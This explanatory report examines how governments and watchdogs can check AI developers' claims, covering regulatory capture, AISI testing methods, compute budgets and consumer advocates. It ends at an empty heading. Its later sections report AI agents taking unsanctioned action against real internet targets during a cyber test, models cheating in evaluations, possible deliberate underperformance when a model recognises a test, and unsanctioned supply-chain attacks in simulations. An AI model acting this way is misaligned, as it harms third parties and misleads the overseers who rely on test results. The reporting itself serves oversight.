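# Technical capacity in government and watchdog groups to check AI developers' claims

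## What AI developers claim and why officials struggle to check it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make public claims about what their models can do, which dangerous things the models cannot do, how well their safeguards work, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. Governments rely on these claims when deciding whether and how strictly to regulate AI. But the developers hold most of the evidence, and few officials have the expertise or access to test the claims themselves. Proposals to address this range from hiring engineers into government to funding outside watchdogs.

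### Four kinds of claim

The claims differ in what would settle them, and in how much of that an outsider can get hold of.

A capability claim states what a model can do, usually as a test score. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it highlighted a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, led with a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. The gap comes from the harness, the software that runs the model through the games and determines what it can carry forward from earlier moves. The foundation got the lower score with its own harness and the higher one with OpenAI's, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

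OpenAI has a reasonable case for its set-up. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could keep its past reasoning and compact long histories. With OpenAI's harness, Sol cleared all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. So both of Astra's scores are real, but an official who sees only one will get a very different picture of the model depending on which one it is.

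This dispute could at least be resolved, because the foundation controls the test and could run the model both ways. An independent rerun under stated conditions confirms a capability claim if it matches the reported result and refutes it if it falls short. Proof that the model had seen the problems in training also refutes the claim. Anyone with an account and enough money can attempt a rerun after release, but before then only the developer and testers it chooses can. The developer keeps the training data both before and after release.

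A developer's risk claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. One documented success would refute the claim, but failed tests can't quite confirm it, because their value depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts and computing time. On the puzzle games, where the developer wanted a high score, two settings tripled the result. On a weapons test, a low score suits the developer, so it has less reason to look for settings that would raise it. The developer also holds the test transcripts, the versions of the model without safeguards, and most of the knowledge of how to get the best performance from it.

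Safeguard claims are claims that a developer's filters and refusals block misuse. An outsider with an ordinary account can undermine a false claim by finding a way around the safeguards and showing that it works repeatedly. Confirming a claim is harder because it requires knowing how often harmful requests get through in actual use. Working out that rate takes usage logs, records of banned accounts and an estimate of the cases the filters missed. The developer has the logs and records, and nobody can make the estimate without them.

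In a conduct claim, a company says it followed its own safety framework, the document in which it promises certain tests and precautions before it trains or releases a stronger model. The evidence is in dated test results, internal memos, sign-offs and the memories of staff, because testing the model cannot show whether the company kept those promises. If the company ran a required pre-release test after release, the claim is false, but an outsider will probably find out only through a legal demand, an audit contract or a whistleblower.

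### Two accounts of regulatory capture

Regulators who cannot check a company's claim have to take the company's word for it. This can lead to what social scientists call regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad rule that officials wrote without industry's influence is not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company lobbied for.

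The economist George Stigler set out the older account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit. In his view, they mostly want the state to limit the entry of rivals. They prefer this to cash because a subsidy attracts new firms to share it, whereas a licensing requirement keeps them out. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

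Stigler's evidence for his theory was thin. He found that American states set looser weight limits for trucks where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and he read this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay a more ordinary explanation, which is that states with long rail hauls may have fewer people, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They also note that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which incumbents defend the barriers that keep competitors out.

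The modern account still holds that industry influences regulation, but no longer assumes which direction it pushes. Companies may want weak rules, unenforced rules or no rules. Moss and Carpenter, who edited the 2013 volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call pressure to reduce regulation "corrosive capture". They judge that it is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand regulation.

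On Stigler's account, a leading developer gains by exaggerating the danger of AI, since frightened legislators might impose licences that small rivals cannot afford. On the modern account, it can also gain by playing the danger down, so a competent checker would have to look for both exaggeration and understatement.

Fear of regulatory capture can lead people to oppose a central government regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against one on the grounds that regulators know less than the firms they oversee, which makes it hard for them not to defer to those firms.

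### Flooding and withholding

Information can be used to capture regulators, as can the more familiar tools of campaign money and job offers, and it can work even on officials whom nobody could buy. The law professor Wendy Wagner described this in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), using US pollution rules as the main case. Information capture is the use of excessive information, and the burden it places on everyone else, to gain control over a regulator's decisions.

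US law requires an agency to consider every comment on a proposed rule, but sets no limit on how long or technical the comments can be. Court rulings encourage participants to submit too much rather than too little. Every extra page takes time and expertise to read. Public-interest groups, which depend on donations and need issues that donors can understand, find it harder and harder to justify taking part, and some drop out. The agency can then be left with material from only one side, and that side can credibly threaten to sue. Wagner blames "filter failure," meaning that agencies, unlike appeals courts, don't limit the length of what they receive. This imbalance can arise without corruption, and even if the company that submits the most material doesn't intend it.

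The article gives much less space to withholding, which it treats as secrecy and deception that also make information difficult or impossible for others to get. Withholding deserves equal attention in AI, and Moritz von Knebel gives it that in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila. Companies can overwhelm a regulator with complex material, or they can share only selected information, so that the regulator decides on industry's data alone. Von Knebel attributes AI regulators' vulnerability mostly to mundane causes. The people who understand frontier models work for the companies, governments struggle to match their pay, intellectual property rights protect much of the relevant information, and the technology changes faster than officials can review it.

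More disclosure helps when a developer withholds information, but it can make matters worse when the developer is flooding a regulator with material. A regulator with enough skilled readers can work through the material, but they can't find a test result that the company never handed over.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues set out the agenda on capture in AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, academia, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, with a few in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy at that point.

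| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem, or supply the metrics and default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold, select or distort information | 9 |
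| Status | Officials defer to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and outlets | 7 |
| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, capture of private regulators, public relations | Job moves, shared loyalties, personal ties, influence over auditors and standards bodies, campaigns aimed at the public | 3 to 6 each |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, hospitality | 4 |
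| Information overload | Companies send more than officials can process | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall official processes | 1 |
| Private threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or damage to reputations | 0 |

Companies withholding information came up in nine interviews, and companies flooding officials with it came up in one. Interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models, and that companies don't say what is in their training data. One person described "stonewalling or slow-walking" in response to official questions. Companies also use technical arguments to set the agenda. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

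Most of the interviewees worried about rules that were too weak or absent. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered in a business with billion-dollar training runs.

Most interviewees also did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about its influence. Wei and colleagues warn against reading their work as proof of capture. They found interviewees through expert lists, searches and referrals, so the sample is not random. The count for each channel of industry influence shows how many interviews raised it as important, not how much it changed policy. At the time, no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so companies had less opportunity to overwhelm regulators with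 information.

More recent evidence on flooding partly supports this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. It does not rule out such capture, because it excluded the reports and articles that commenters attached, where any flooding might appear, and because public comments don't show what happened in private meetings or what a company left out.

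### A darker reading from the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that policymakers should treat such capture as an emergency. Through ten months of weekly meetings and a review of earlier research, they listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and revolving doors to hype and disregard for existing law. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles: 25 from their own collection, used to validate the list, and 75 Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They counted 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

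The figure of 249 depends heavily on how the articles were labelled and which ones were chosen. Two people labelled each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, their labels did not overlap at all. They settled their disagreements by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected set but only 3% of the Reuters set. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture, and they acknowledge that relying on Reuters may skew the results.

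The study also conflicts less with the 2024 interviews than its tone suggests. It counts a news report of lobbying as an instance of a capture mechanism, but under the two-part definition, lobbying is only influence until someone shows that it produced a policy against the public interest. News coverage is also a poor way to detect withholding, because reporters can't write about a test result that a company has kept secret from them.

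### Who should do the checking

Both groups of researchers want more scrutiny from outside industry. Birhane and colleagues favour independent audits, investigative journalism and work that exposes lobbying. Wei and colleagues call for technical expertise in government and civil society, funding that does not come from industry, stronger transparency and ethics rules, and earlier access to policymaking for people outside the companies. They also suggest reporting and monitoring requirements, which would let regulators verify what industry tells them. They add watchdogs, public advocates, advisory boards and independent review of rules, all drawn from older literature on regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues describe their proposals as preliminary and did not test them.

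This debate has produced five proposals for who should check developers' claims. Governments could hire technical staff to run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Watchdog groups could investigate developers and regulators from outside, alongside public advocates with a formal right to argue the public's case before a regulator. Developers could keep testing their own models and pay external auditors to verify the results against a standard. A standing advisory board of outside experts could question the evidence, usually in public, before a regulator relies on it. A separate body could review the rules and ask whether the officials who wrote them had good reason to believe what the companies told them.

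## The case for technical staff inside government

Officials who can test a model themselves do not have to rely on the developer's claims about what it can do. Britain has a public body for this purpose, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has a testing centre in its Commerce Department, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since then.

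### What a regulator cannot do without testers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued when the institute opened in 2023 that governments can regulate AI effectively only if they understand it better than they did at the time. In June of that year, the UK's technology department had only one AI researcher, according to AISI (2024).

An agency without its own testers can ask for a company's results on a weapons test, but it can't tell how hard the company tried to make the model succeed. It has to trust or distrust the results without checking them. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, governments around the world don't want to depend on either companies' own claims or classified assessments by the US government.

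An agency without testers will also struggle to write a precise rule. A law that tells developers to "test for dangerous cyber abilities" leaves open which tasks they use, what tools the model gets, how long it may work, and whether its safeguards are on. A developer could comply with a test so limited that even a dangerous model would look harmless. Someone who has run these tests knows which gaps matter. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) drew on three years of testing to propose practices that could later inform formal technical standards, though AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

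A government that buys expertise or relies on what outside groups publish still needs someone on staff to write the contract, notice when a test was too easy, and decide which report to believe when two conflict. People who have never run an evaluation are badly placed to do this.

Supporters also say that a state body has some unique advantages. AISI argued in 2024 that government evaluators can use national security information to assess risks. A public institute can also run the same tests on rival companies' models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that AISI has used the same cyber-skill tests since 2023, so it can compare a new model with older ones.

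Much of this argument comes from the British government and its institute. Both have a stake in the conclusion, so their testing record is better evidence than their reasons for wanting to test.

### From a claim to a result

Testers need the developer's permission, called pre-deployment access, to test a model before its public release. AISI has no legal power to demand this access, and its access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). To measure what a model can do, testers also need a version with its safeguards switched off, because a refusal looks the same as a failure in the final score.

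Next, testers choose tasks, which determine what kind of claim the test can settle. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes several types. Question sets measure knowledge. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology, and people with relevant PhDs scored only 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. In human uplift studies, testers give people access to a model and measure how much it helps them, which comes much closer than a question set to settling whether a novice could do something dangerous.

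Then they have to elicit the model's full ability, which depends on the harness, as it did in the puzzle games. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside harnesses raised average success on a set of real software bugs by almost 40% over a basic one, so a score from the basic harness partly reflects the harness's limits.

Testers must also decide how much computing the model may use on each attempt. They usually count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

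After the runs, staff read the transcripts, which record what the model did step by step. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's practice, explains that a pass rate is not enough because two models with the same score may behave quite differently, and a bug in the test software can spoil the result. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Long runs produce more text than anyone can read closely, so AISI has built and published software that helps evaluators decide which parts to investigate and check their interpretation against the record.

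A model may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI typically repeats each task ten times, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. Even ten failures in a row don't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time, which is often enough to be dangerous, will still fail all ten runs about 6% of the time.

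Finally, the testers report their results and the test conditions: the budget, whether safeguards were on, and how the simulated target differed from a real one. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes completed its first shared guidance on good practice, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced. AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat those tests and have to take AISI's word for the results.

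### A cheap test can make a model look safe

The computing budget for a test can change the answer to a policy question. The clearest evidence is research AISI published on 3 July on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. MLex covered it the same day in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how scores changed as the token limit rose. It recorded how many tokens each successful run needed to reach its solution, so the score at any limit is the share of all runs that succeeded within it. If the score is still climbing at the highest limit tested, the tester has found only a minimum for what the model can do.

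The researchers expressed cyber ability as a time horizon. Models succeed less often on tasks that take a skilled human longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the same models had a horizon of about 14 hours.

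If a government required extra precautions for any model able to do eight hours of a skilled attacker's work, a tester using the smaller budget would find the best models well below that threshold, while a tester using the larger one would find them well above it.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert around 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have seen every model fail every attempt, and might have concluded that none of them could do it.

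The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend at the frontier was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. An official who relies on tests with small budgets would therefore underestimate both the current risk and how fast it is growing.

Testers had decent reasons for setting low token limits. Limits keep tests affordable and comparable, and until recently a larger budget rarely changed the result, as AISI explained in March 2026. The savings are large. The cyber suite in the research had 71 tasks with five runs each, so a limit of 50 million tokens per run allows nearly 18 billion tokens for one model, compared with less than 1 billion at the lower limit.

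More computing doesn't help on every test, however. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the fullest account. In it, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, raised computing budgets beyond the usual published levels on five tests outside cybersecurity. Scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The gains were 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software engineering tests, and the score barely changed on a test of medical conversations. The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the mathematics sample had only 12 problems.

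The baseline also matters. AISI's briefing reports a gain of about 25% on the software tests, measured from 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure from the top of the range that other testers already use, where little improvement remains. In the cyber tests, the software also showed models whether they had succeeded and let them keep trying if they hadn't. That seems reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but it would be much less realistic for, say, a medical question.

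The case for large testing budgets is strong in cybersecurity and weaker elsewhere. An agency needs staff who know which tests require large budgets, or it will waste money on some tests and miss dangers by spending too little on others.

### What government testers have found

AISI's broadest publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers more than 30 systems. The models tested completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, though some had become much harder to break. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier.

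These results went beyond what any one developer could publish, because they covered rival companies' models. They also showed that safeguards don't reliably hold. But AISI chose to describe trends rather than compare particular models or developers, so readers can't use the report to check a specific company's claim. AISI also acknowledged that it may underestimate what models can do at their best. It estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, and called this an upper bound. In 2026, using a stricter standard for success, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

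In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Such a claim also advertises the model's power, so this was a good test of whether an outside body could tell a real advance from marketing. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

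AISI confirmed that Anthropic had a considerably more capable model, Mythos Preview, and found that its lead was in long sequences of steps. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that the model performed about as well as its competitors on easier, isolated tasks. AISI added that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

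Some retellings left out this caveat. CEPA wrote that AISI had warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI's conclusion was about small, weakly defended company systems. The model had failed to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's range for industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office-network part. An official who read only CEPA's summary would have been misled, which is a fairly good reason for governments to employ people who can understand the original.

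Relying on the April result for long would also have been a mistake. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI called it one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. OpenAI could not easily have made this comparison itself, because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general release for competitors to test.

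In July 2026, the British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to make the weights, the files needed to run it, freely available. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

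The joint team also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. This may matter more than the model's place in the ranking, because anyone would soon be able to download it. The assessment went beyond Moonshot's account by comparing the model with its rivals and testing its safeguards, but it did not set out to check particular claims by the company. CAISI called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the team could run. The estimate of the model's overall cyber ability came from those 41 tasks alone and was less certain than the estimates for other models.

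The latest results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attacker wouldn't need much money for such a run, but would need a model with its cyber safeguards off, as they were in the test.

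Before Astra's release, OpenAI explained that it had rated the model as more dangerous than Sol. It had placed Sol at its "High" level, but its preliminary tests of Astra could not rule out the higher "Critical" level, which covers models able to attack well-protected targets without human help. AISI's results support that ranking, but they are harder to reconcile with another assessment. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The results may differ because the two testers used different targets. Zero Energy had no security team watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 reported. A minister's adviser would need to know these details before deciding that either tester was wrong.

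Across these evaluations, government testers mostly confirmed or extended what developers had already acknowledged. None found a major false claim by a company about what its model could do. That might mean the claims were accurate, or that developers who volunteer for testing have less to hide. Some corrections also happen privately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests, and Britain's AI minister, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described work with developers to fix such flaws before wide use. Private fixes are useful for safety, but they leave the public with little evidence of how often developers were wrong.

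### Can examiners keep up?

Critics might doubt that any government team can keep up with the models it tests. The best models now beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on AISI's biology and chemistry questions. In Zero Energy, the models found routes that AISI had not intentionally included. If a model outperforms its evaluators, they may miss a brilliant answer or accept a convincing wrong one.

In cybersecurity, testers can see that an attack worked even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves, because software can check whether the model took control of the network. Laboratory protocols are harder to check, because the steps may look right to an expert and still fail. AISI dealt with this partly by having models' protocols tried out in a real laboratory, which is presumably slower and more expensive than marking answers.

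More worryingly, a model might recognise the test and do badly on purpose. In 2025 AISI found that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. A model that can work this out could in principle adjust its behaviour, though this agent wasn't necessarily trying to fool anyone.

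This affects low scores much more than high ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success still proves the model can do at least that much. A failure, however, becomes even weaker evidence as models learn more about their testers. Government testers will therefore probably remain good at showing that a model is dangerous and get worse at showing that one is safe. Private testers have the same problem, so this is a reason for governments to keep hiring staff and building tests rather than leave the work to them. Models beat AISI's first company-network range in April 2026, and by December they had also beaten the hardest of the ranges that the institute built to replace it.

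### Testing can itself cause harm

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to give it a chance to try. On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet (*Incident Report*, 2026). This happened in 10 of 122 runs, mostly with one model. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

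AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had set up a system to watch the test as it ran, so it was general security monitoring that caught the behaviour, three days after it began. In several cases, only a person's alertness kept the agents from succeeding.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it had made those changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

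Defenders of government testing can fairly reply that the danger comes from the models and the tests, whoever runs them. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that Irregular had incidents in its own testing environment involving more than one developer's models. Developers run dangerous tests too, and closing AISI would not stop them. But each additional tester adds some risk. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drew on consultations with 39 experts. One of the report's authors warned that outside access could lead to stolen intellectual property or give state-backed hackers an opening, and that these risks "remain poorly mapped", as quoted in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

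A government that wants its own testers therefore has to pay for security engineers as well as evaluators. It may then learn things that ability scores would not reveal. By late September, AISI was running simulations to look for the kind of behaviour that had surprised it in July. In them, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

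## The case for watchdog groups and public advocates

Government testers may have reasons to be lenient with a developer. AISI could lose its voluntary access to the developer's next model if it published a harsh report, and a team that helped repair a safeguard might hesitate to announce that the repair didn't work. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for either reason, but outsiders can't rule it out while the most sensitive tests stay secret. Watchdog groups and public advocates could check both the companies and the officials who test their models.

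### Tripartism

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the best-known version of this argument in *Tripartism* (1991). They start from a firm and a regulator that deal with each other only once. The firm gains by evading the rules and the regulator gains by enforcing them harshly, though both would do better if the firm complied and the regulator showed some flexibility. If they deal with each other for years, each can reward the other's good behaviour and punish betrayal, so cooperation can last.

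The conditions that support honest cooperation between a regulator and a firm also help a corrupt bargain last. A regulator with wide discretion and a long relationship with one firm can overlook violations in return for favours or a future job, or simply to avoid conflict. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff, or have one agency cover several industries. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these measures also weaken honest cooperation.

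Their alternative, tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same legal standing as the regulator to sue the firm. Suppose a firm could save $10 million by skipping a safety measure. Normally it only has to persuade one agency to ignore the violation. Under tripartism, persuading the agency helps the firm much less, because the group can also see the violation and sue.

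A firm could also try to capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is contestable standing, which lets other groups compete for the seat. A group that becomes lenient with the firm then risks being exposed and replaced by a rival, and the firm would have to win over each successor.

This remedy needs rivals who know enough to notice when the current group has become too lenient, and someone impartial to award the seat. In AI, few groups can evaluate a frontier model, and a regulator that awarded the seat could pick a friendly one. Competition might also push groups to reject sensible compromises to prove their independence. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for not taking the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and concludes that their proposals probably won't make regulation serve the general welfare better.

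### Testers, campaigners and advocates

Existing watchdogs have far fewer rights than this, and they work in different ways. Independent testing groups, such as ARC Prize and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), run models themselves or reanalyse developers' data. METR is a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do without human help. Testing groups need technical staff, computing power and methods that people trust.

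Campaigning and investigative groups compare what a company promised with what it did. They use published policies, leaks, interviews and legal filings, and take their findings to journalists or officials. This can work without access to a model, so it suits claims about a company's conduct.

A public advocate typically has the formal right to submit evidence to a regulator, question the company's witnesses and appeal the decision. The regulator has to address the advocate's arguments, whereas it could ignore a blog post. But an advocate needs a proceeding to take part in, and AI regulation has few, so the evidence on how well advocates work comes from older industries.

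### Lower profits for electric utilities

In most American states, a public utility commission decides how much an electricity company may charge. The company presents its costs at a rate review and asks for a certain level of profit. Like an AI developer, it holds most of the evidence. Customers have a lot at stake, but they could not realistically take part in such a complex legal process on their own, as the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* explains. State legislatures responded by creating independent consumer advocates with a budget and the authority to represent customers. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) count 31 states that did so in the 25 years from 1970.

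In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) tested whether these offices affect regulators' decisions. They compared rate reviews for US electric utilities from 1980 to 2007 in states with and without an advocate. They controlled for differences between the states, including some they could not observe directly.

The main outcome was the allowed return on equity, the rate of profit a commission lets shareholders earn on their investment. Fremeth and colleagues found that it was 0.45 percentage points lower on average in states with an advocate, which comes to $4.5 million a year for a utility with $1 billion of equity. They put the average effect at $7.9 million, or 3.7% of operating income. Households also paid lower rates relative to other types of customer. RMI, an American energy research organisation, cites a 2013 estimate, based on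 data from 1990 to 2007, that advocates cut the average household's electricity bill by $42 a year, or 3.6%.

Utilities also had fewer rate reviews in states with an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues think the utilities were strategically postponing requests for higher prices. If so, an advocate can change a company's behaviour before any hearing.

This is decent evidence that advocates affect decisions, but it doesn't prove that they caused the whole difference. A wave of public anger over electricity prices could lead a legislature to create an advocate and also make the commission tougher, and controlling for lasting differences between states would not fully remove that problem. The results cover profits and prices, and don't show whether the advocates caught utilities making false claims. An advocate could win a lower return by exposing inflated costs, or just by arguing harder for its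 side.

A right to take part doesn't always help the people it is meant for. In Ontario, large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation before the energy regulator, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s Energy Sector* (2016). If any member of the public could appear before an AI regulator, large companies that buy AI services could similarly dominate. A dedicated office would at least give ordinary users someone whose job is to represent them.

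### Weaker rights in insurance

Insurance is a less encouraging example. Individual policyholders have little reason to spend months on a regulatory dispute, while insurers can share the cost of lobbying. Law professor Daniel Schwarcz's 2013 chapter *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* starts from this imbalance and examines state programmes meant to bring consumers' views into insurance regulation.

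The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate, has a programme of consumer representatives. They can attend meetings and comment on proposals, but they don't have the powers a utility advocate has in a formal case. The NAIC also chooses the representatives, although they are supposed to scrutinise it.

Schwarcz (2011) told a US Senate committee that the NAIC's work on helping consumers compare policies had ranged from preliminary to inadequate. It had only recently begun such work in home and car insurance, after years of consumer pressure. It had also refused to publish data on insurers' conduct in the market, or on where property insurance was available and affordable. Consumers attended meetings, but regulators withheld the data consumers needed to check the industry. This is one expert's criticism rather than a measured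 effect like the one in electricity, but it is a good reason not to equate attending meetings with tripartism.

### Advocates inside an agency

Legislators can also place an advocate inside the agency itself. The law professor Margo Schlanger calls such a unit an "Office of Goodness". According to *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger 2014), Congress often creates one when it wants an agency to respect a value, such as civil liberties, that is not central to the agency's mission. Presidents have also created them, for various political ends.

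An AI agency whose main job was to promote the industry could have an office like this for public safety. Its staff could see internal documents and object to a decision while it was still a draft, which an outside group usually can't do. But these offices only advise, so colleagues can ignore them. They also depend on the agency's leaders for information and staff. Objecting too often may get an adviser left out of meetings, so some advisers may stop objecting.

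In an earlier version of the article, Schlanger warns against taking the effectiveness of these offices for granted. Unless the goal is purely cosmetic, she argues, someone has to design each office's tools carefully and maintain its influence and commitment. External advocates are still needed, because someone outside has to notice if the office stops speaking up.

### One model with two scores

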